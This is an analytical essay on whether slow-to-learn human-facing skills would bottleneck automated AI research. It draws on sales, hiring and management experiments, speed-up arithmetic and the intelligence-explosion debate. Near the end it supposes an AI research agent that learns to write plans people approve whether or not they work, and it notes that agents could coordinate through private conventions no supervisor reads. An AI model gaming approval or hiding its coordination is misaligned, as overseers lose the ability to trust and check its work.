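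Simulated customers could teach some of the same firmness, since repeated requests for a discount are easy to imitate. A trick like inventing a vote is harder to anticipate, and Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers are usually more cooperative than real ones, so a developer would need people to supply new tricks. The developer wouldn't need many people, because a few hundred office workers and journalists found enough weaknesses to keep Anthropic busy for months, and each trick can be replayed thousands of times in training.

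Limited memory is an uncertain explanation for bad orders. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames Mona's orders on its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, because Mona loses track of an order once the record of it drops out. But Backlund and Petersson found no clear link in Vending-Bench between an agent's breakdown and the point at which its context window filled up. Some agents also don't check their stock when they can. In AutoVend, where agents could look it up at any time, Kimi K3 ordered another 80 units of a product that was not selling when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. Better software, or training in a simulated warehouse, could correct this without real customers.

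Luna was probably lenient for two reasons. It forgot the handbook, which explains why it did not apply the rule. But it also knew about at least six late arrivals and responded with more warnings and training, as a manager who remembered the rule might have done to avoid an unpleasant conversation. Andon Labs could separate the two causes by keeping the policy permanently in another agent's instructions and seeing whether that agent acts sooner.

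The agents' failure to improve on the job is also weak evidence about what live learning could achieve. Claudius and Luna could keep notes, but there is no report that anyone used the shops' results to adjust the underlying models. Without such adjustments, the agents could carry lessons from one day to the next only in their notes. An agent trained on thousands of shops' results might improve, but only as fast as the shops produced results.

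### Sales calls and job interviews

Controlled experiments with real customers are more informative than trials in single shops. In an experiment published by Xueming Luo and colleagues in 2019, a financial services company made scripted sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, using people for some calls and a chatbot for others. The chatbot sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones when it did not say it was a machine, but purchases fell by almost 80 per cent when it said so at the start of the call. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine kept the calls shorter and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

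The effect was smaller for customers with more experience of AI, and when the chatbot identified itself later in the call. The words of the sales pitch were not the problem, so more practice at selling might not have helped. Recorded calls by human sellers don't show how customers react when a seller says it is a machine, so a company that wants to be honest with its customers has to collect new data. With thousands of calls a day, this would not take long.

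James Choi and colleagues (2025) studied debt collection calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, and found AI callers much less effective than human ones. Handing the case to a person after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid slightly less, and they were more likely to miss later payments. The researchers think a promise made to a machine may feel less binding. If they are right, an AI collector could say everything a good human collector says and still recover less money.

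AI does better when the other person wants the conversation to go well. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then judged every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12 per cent more job offers, and were 18 per cent more likely to start work and 17 per cent more likely to work there for at least 30 days. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

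The applicants knew they were talking to an AI, and about 5 per cent ended the interview for that reason. But 78 per cent of those offered a choice chose the AI. The transcripts suggest that it did well because its interviews brought out more information relevant to the job. The AI followed an interview guide and did not need to learn from tens of thousands of interviews to match the recruiters. People made the hiring decisions, so the experiment tested the AI's interviewing and not its judgement of the applicants.

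Other evidence suggests that language models judge job applicants differently from human recruiters. In *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, Abril, Rangel and Zanoni had human recruiters choose which candidates to refer for a job, and had language models do the same task while impersonating recruiters with similar traits. The two groups' decisions followed distinctly different patterns. A developer therefore cannot assume that a simulated recruiter will respond to an applicant as a real one would, although the study does not show whose choices were better.

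### Why management is slow to learn

A seller gets a separate result from each customer, but a manager may get only one from a whole team. In 2015, Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton estimated the effect of bosses at a large company whose workers' output was easy to count. Replacing a boss in the worst tenth with one in the best tenth raised a team's output by about 11 per cent, roughly as much as adding a tenth member to a team of nine.

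Suppose a developer wants to detect an improvement half that size, say 5 per cent, and that yearly output varies between similar teams with a standard deviation of 30 per cent. The formula used earlier for comparing two chatbots gives 16 × 30²/5², or 576 teams for each version of the AI manager. With nine people in each team, that is over 5,000 employees per version, and the test takes a year. Comparing each team with its own previous year would reduce the number to about 207 teams per version if the two years' outputs have a correlation of 0.8. A very large employer could run that test, but it would still allow only one round of learning a year.

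Many jobs have no output that is easy to count, and some of a manager's effects take a long time to appear. Virginia Minni studied careers at a multinational company and found that good managers help workers move into jobs that suit them better, with benefits still visible seven years later. A developer who judged managers on this year's output would miss much of this benefit, and might penalise a manager who let a good worker transfer to another team.

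A company can't easily run several experiments on the same team either. If an agent randomly excuses some workers for being late and warns others, the workers will talk and notice the difference. Those who were warned will feel that the manager is unfair, so their response will reflect the unequal treatment as well as the warning.

The problem is worse when people have an ongoing relationship. By the time Luna considered dismissing the late worker, the worker had seen for months that lateness had no serious consequences. A stricter manager who took over the team would inherit that history. The developer also could not work out from Luna's records how a stricter manager would have done from the start. Reweighting the records would fail, as it does for long conversations, because managing one employee for a year takes a long series of decisions.

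Employees' opinions can be collected sooner, but they have the same weakness as users' ratings of a chatbot. The staff of Andon Market seem to have liked their working conditions while the shop lost money. A system trained on their approval might learn to overlook lateness.

Part of management consists of following known procedures. In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile plants free advice on standard practices such as recording defects and keeping track of stock. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. These practices were already common elsewhere, so an AI manager could learn them from text rather than from its own results. Claudius similarly improved when Anthropic made it check costs before quoting a price. Text is less useful for learning how to apply a procedure to a particular person, such as deciding whether a worker's lateness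 calls for a warning or a change of shift.

A short test that predicted long-term results would reduce the delay. Ben Weidmann, Yixian Xu and David Deming (2025) developed one for human leaders. People led groups of AI agents in solving problems, and also led several randomly assigned groups of people. The researchers estimated each leader's own effect on a team by comparing how well those human groups did. Skill at leading AI agents correlated at 0.81 with skill at leading people. The best leaders of both asked more questions and took turns more in conversation.

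This is the strongest evidence that simulated people can stand in for a real team. A company could use such a test to compare many possible human leaders in an afternoon. Using it to train an AI leader is riskier, because the people in the experiment relied on social skills from ordinary life, while an AI leader could spend thousands of rounds learning the AI agents' quirks. Facebook's bargaining agents practised against a frozen copy, and their scores improved against the copy but not against people. The experiment's tasks were also short, so no follower had time to burn out, hold a grudge or look for another job. A developer could find out whether the test still works for an AI leader by training one on AI followers and then assigning it at random to human teams. Short tasks might give a first answer in a few weeks, but the developer would have to follow the teams for two years to learn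 whether they still wanted to work for it by then.

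## Whether automated AI research needs human-facing skills

An AI manager may need years to find out whether people want to keep working for it. That would delay AI research only if the research depends on AI systems that manage people. The fifth premise of the bottleneck argument is that the capability loop needs human-facing skills. If it does, one necessary skill that is slow to learn would be enough to delay the loop.

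### The work of an AI laboratory

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides the development of a leading model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up computing systems and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. A laboratory also has to coordinate this work, pay for it and find out what users want.

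| Task | What shows whether it went well | Is a person the counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Having ideas | Experiments | No |
| Writing code | Tests, and running the program | No, though a person may review it |
| Running experiments | Measurements | Only if people are the subjects |
| Analysing results | Further experiments | No |
| Choosing a direction | Progress months later | No, though colleagues may have to agree |
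| Coordinating the work | Whether the others deliver | Only if the others are people |
| Raising money | Investment | Yes |
| Learning what users want | What users do and say | Yes |

In the first four rows, the feedback comes mostly from a computer, though it can still be slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that researchers take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm really improved a model. They are waiting for a training run, and better human-facing skills would not shorten it.

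Coordination is the research skill that changes most when AI systems take over the work. In a human laboratory it is a human-facing skill, because someone has to explain the plan, settle disputes and notice who is stuck. In a laboratory staffed by AI agents, each agent coordinates with other agents, often copies of the same model. The Hanabi agents scored badly with unfamiliar partners because they relied on private conventions, but laboratory agents would work with the partners they had practised with. They could therefore learn teamwork by self-play, as long as no human supervisor had to read their messages.

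Agents working in teams would still have to spend effort on coordination. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, which holds that the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. But this is a problem of organisation, and agents can test different ways of organising themselves much faster than people can.

AI has already replaced some human contact at work. An Anthropic employee says the office used to depend on small favours, such as helping a colleague run a script, which left people a little indebted to one another. Claude now does these favours faster, without leaving anyone indebted.

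### What a wait for people costs

A project's critical path is the chain of steps that sets how long the whole project takes, because each step must wait for the one before. Suppose that waiting for people takes up a share h of the time on that path, and that AI makes everything else s times faster. By Amdahl's law, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If s is 100, the project runs about 17 times faster when people account for 5 per cent of the time, and 4.8 times faster when they account for 20 per cent. Even infinitely fast machines would raise these figures only to 20 and 5.

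The formula assumes that h is fixed, but a laboratory can change it. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of which are spent waiting for people to review code. If s is 100, the other 80 days shrink to 0.8 and the project takes 20.8 days, a speed-up of 4.8. If people review only a quarter of the changes, the wait falls to 5 days and the speed-up rises to about 17. If the laboratory keeps every review but divides them among five times as many reviewers, the wait falls to 4 days and the speed-up rises to about 21. Neither remedy requires an AI system to learn anything about people, but neither would shorten some steps, such as one executive's decision to release a model.

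A laboratory can also use the extra speed to do more work instead of finishing sooner, which is the idea behind Gustafson's law. If it keeps the 100-day schedule and the 20 days of human decisions, it can run 100 times as many experiments in the remaining 80 days. This helps only if people can make good use of 100 times as much evidence in their decisions. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue.

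More importantly for the fifth premise, h measures time spent waiting for people, not time spent learning to deal with them. If a researcher takes a week to approve an experiment, h is high, even though the AI system only had to send a short description. If an AI fundraiser needed five years of practice with investors, h could still be close to zero, because a human fundraiser would do the job in the meantime. A high h shows that a laboratory runs partly at human speed, but it supports the premise only if removing the wait would take a socially skilled AI system.

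*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that each 1 per cent improvement in AI technology reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. If μ is 1, doubling the level of technology halves that share, for example from 20 per cent to 10, and doubling it again leaves 5. The share never reaches zero. The economist Parker Whitfill concludes more generally that if AI research includes tasks that only people can do, those tasks will always limit progress. But if the limit starts to matter only after a thousandfold speed-up, it would do little to slow the transition.

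### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, sorted them into categories, and had Claude judge how far AI had taken over each one. AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. No category was fully autonomous, but AI at least collaborated in more than 90 per cent of the work.

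Claude was therefore grading Claude, and the sample could not include corridor conversations, so the estimate may miss some of the human-facing work. The remaining 74 per cent is not a measure of h, because AI also does much of the labour in that share and the estimate counts tasks, not days on the critical path. If h were 74 per cent, Amdahl's law would cap the overall speed-up at 1.35 times, however fast the AI became.

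Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI completed 91.3 per cent of code changes, but only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge new code counted as fully autonomous, meaning that people had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88.1 per cent can therefore include both changes that took three short messages and changes whose core a researcher rewrote by hand.

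The company also said in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt. A month later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though the October one at least included figures.

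METR, an outside organisation that tests what AI systems can do, looked for the speed-up at Anthropic by examining internal data and interviewing staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to this summary, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI probably caused most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

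A doubling is also weak evidence about h. Amdahl's law predicts a doubling if people account for none of the time and AI doubles the speed of everything, but also if people account for 45 per cent of the time and AI makes the rest 11 times faster. In the first case progress could speed up a great deal more, while in the second it could barely exceed its present pace unless the laboratory changed what people do.

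### Social skill or research judgement

When a researcher corrects an AI agent, the agent may have misjudged the science or misunderstood the researcher. Only misunderstanding the researcher is a failure of human-facing skill, and most of the evidence suggests that the agent misjudged the science.

Anthropic tested models' scientific judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions, selected because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which had been shown how the session ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher did. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64 per cent. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' proposals won only about 20 per cent of the time. The test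 involved no persuasion or management, so the models fell short in their judgement about experiments.

OpenAI's agents also have weaknesses in work that doesn't involve people. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they complete 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low ones. By this analogy, people are left with the work that is harder for the agent, whether or not it involves other people.

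Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more someone knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. This suggests that directing the agent well depends on knowledge of the subject, though experts may also give clearer instructions.

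AI agents can do research without interacting with people when someone has fixed the goal. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared findings with one another. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

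In mathematics, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A computer-checkable version followed a day after the proof. The proof's correctness did not depend on persuading, teaching or managing anyone, though mathematicians had already identified the problem as worth solving.

Understanding what a researcher wants is a human-facing skill, and AI agents need it as long as people give the orders. They seem to be acquiring it quickly. Anthropic, again using a Claude model as the judge, reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. In one case, thousands of training jobs were crashing, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with little explanation of the cause. It found the faulty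 setting in about two hours. The researchers who use these agents all day are live counterparts who notice mistakes within minutes or hours, like the programmers who use Composer. So for this skill the fifth premise is true but the fourth is false.

General-purpose models already argue as well as elite debaters in typed conversations, so a lack of persuasive skill is unlikely to hold back AI research agents. A defender of the premise could still argue that these agents need human-facing skills because choosing a research direction is partly social. Laboratories have more ideas than computing power, so researchers have to win colleagues over, and young researchers learn much of their taste from older ones. An AI agent that wants computing time from a human committee would also need to persuade it. A likelier problem than weak persuasion is that an agent rewarded for getting its plans approved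 would learn to write plans that people approve, whether or not they work.

People also keep some decisions because they want to, not because AI systems lack a skill. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. An AI with better social skills would not end that arrangement, and it is not obvious that anyone should want it to.

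### The dispute over bottlenecks

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, argued that automated research could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve faster and faster without more computer chips. Their argument depends on the returns to research, r. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, software becomes 2^r times as good. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI.

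Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of research grows in proportion to software quality. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. If r is 1.5, this factor is 0.79, so each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas doublings slow down if r is below 1. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, the eleventh would take about 18 days.

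If every doubling also requires a month of waiting for people, the first takes seven months instead of six. The eleventh takes about seven weeks instead of 18 days, and waiting accounts for more than 60 per cent of that time. A small dependence on people can therefore have little effect at the start of an explosion and still determine its final speed, so both sides could be right about different stages.

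In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. Their model includes the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the limits of software, but not the need for social skills. If AI research needs little from people, as the task list suggests, leaving those skills out makes little difference to the estimates.

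Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI, expect the real world to slow AI progress. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu said that calling AI's advance an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, since the accompanying changes in farming, transport, finance and law mattered as well as engines. On this view, AI and the economy grow together, and the economy supplies the chips, data and practical problems that make AI systems more capable. Erdil and Matthew Barnett also argued that year that a scientist's job involves much more than reasoning, so an AI system able to do all of it could already do most other jobs.

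This last argument comes closest to supporting the fifth premise. It applies well to a medical researcher, who handles equipment, recruits patients and supervises assistants, but less well to AI research, where the equipment is a computer and the assistants can be programs. Erdil and Besiroglu's stronger objection is that researchers need computing power to test ideas, so a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for the same machines. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), tested this with data from leading laboratories and got opposite answers from two reasonable methods. One suggested that research labour can readily replace computing power, and the other that it cannot. Either way, a shortage of chips would slow AI research without making human-facing skills necessary.

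Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limit concerns learning from deployment. The safety worries that slowed self-driving cars hardly apply in a data centre, where a failed training experiment usually wastes only electricity and time. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates faster improvement of models from wider effects that depend on adoption, and most of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is about those wider effects. They do raise one doubt about research itself, noting that the number of AI papers has grown exponentially without a clear matching rise in progress, partly because researchers crowd around popular ideas. Copies of one model might crowd around the same ideas even more than human researchers do.

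Patel used to be a sceptic. In a June 2025 essay he argued that language models were less useful than they seemed because they did not learn on the job. He compared using one to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next, who has never touched the instrument and could not learn to play from notes alone. But he also thought that if someone solved this problem, copies of one model could work in every job in the economy, pool what they learned, and might become superintelligent that way without any further advance in algorithms.

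In November 2026 Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind, in large part because of how fast AI had progressed in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics is good evidence for the first forecast, because AI research also has goals that a computer can score, though less cleanly. It is weaker evidence for the second, which also covers teachers and managers. Erdil remains more cautious. In a debate Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029.

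*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by economists and METR researchers, takes a position between the two. It examines when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) lists bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including data, computing power and experiments, but not a shortage of social skill. METR does not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

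### Money from customers

Human-facing skills could still affect AI research by helping to fund it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a loop in which better AI produces more output, which pays for more computing power and data. If AI systems brought in much more revenue because they could sell, teach and manage, those skills would speed up research even if no researcher used them.

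The effect depends on how fast computing power is already growing. Suppose a laboratory's computing power grows fourfold a year, and better salesmanship pays for an extra 20 per cent. The laboratory then reaches any given level of computing power about seven weeks earlier. If growth slowed to 40 per cent a year, the gain would be about six and a half months. Extra sales revenue therefore matters most if computing power limits research and has become hard to afford.

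It is also slow, because data centres take time to build. The company can earn money in other ways, such as selling AI that writes code. People can negotiate with investors and large customers while the research goes on, so these negotiations delay an experiment only if the company runs out of money before they end.

### Models built to serve people

The answer also depends on what a laboratory wants to improve. A laboratory that wants each model to be better than the last at AI research can measure success with research tasks. But if it wants each model to be a better tutor, adviser or colleague, part of the research is finding out what helps people, and those experiments involve people interacting with the model.

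Faster research alone would not have prevented OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A laboratory with a million automated researchers could have produced a thousand candidate models that week, but it would still have needed a reliable way to tell which were good for users.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses the possibility that only narrow capabilities accelerate. A laboratory could then have superhuman AI researchers that build models only moderately better at tutoring than earlier ones. The bottleneck argument would be wrong, but AI systems would still improve more slowly at dealing with people than at building AI systems.

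### Better researchers and fewer conversations

The natural reply is that superhuman AI researchers would soon become more than moderately good at building tutors, because they would write more accurate user simulators and invent algorithms that learn more from each conversation. The argument in Forethought's article on data bottlenecks relies on the second improvement.

Better simulators could reduce the number of people needed for a test, but not replace them entirely. Suppose a simulator predicts each person's result before the conversation, and its predictions have a correlation of ρ with the actual results. By adjusting for the predictions, a developer can shrink the required sample to (1 − ρ²) times its former size. A test that needs 10,000 conversations would need only 1,900 if the correlation were 0.9, but 9,600 if it were about 0.2, as Peng and colleagues found for digital twins.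 Automated researchers therefore have plenty of room to improve simulators, and they can do much of that work on existing recordings. But they cannot know whether a simulator predicts reactions to a new kind of tutor until some people have used the tutor.

More efficient learning helps less when the feedback is poor. People learn from few examples, yet the therapists in Goldberg's study did not improve with experience. An AI therapist that learned as efficiently from the same information would not improve either. Automated researchers would also have to design better experiments, for instance by assigning techniques at random and following patients for longer. They could plan such a study in minutes, but they would still have to wait to see how the patients fared.

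Automated researchers could reduce the number of times they have to wait for results from people. If a developer improves an AI manager by trial and error over 50 rounds of six months each, the work takes 25 years. A developer with a good theory of what makes people work well together might need only three rounds, or 18 months. Psychologists have studied management for a century and still disagree about much of it, so it is uncertain whether theory can replace that many trials. But they have never had a million automated researchers to reanalyse every study and work out which experiment to run next.
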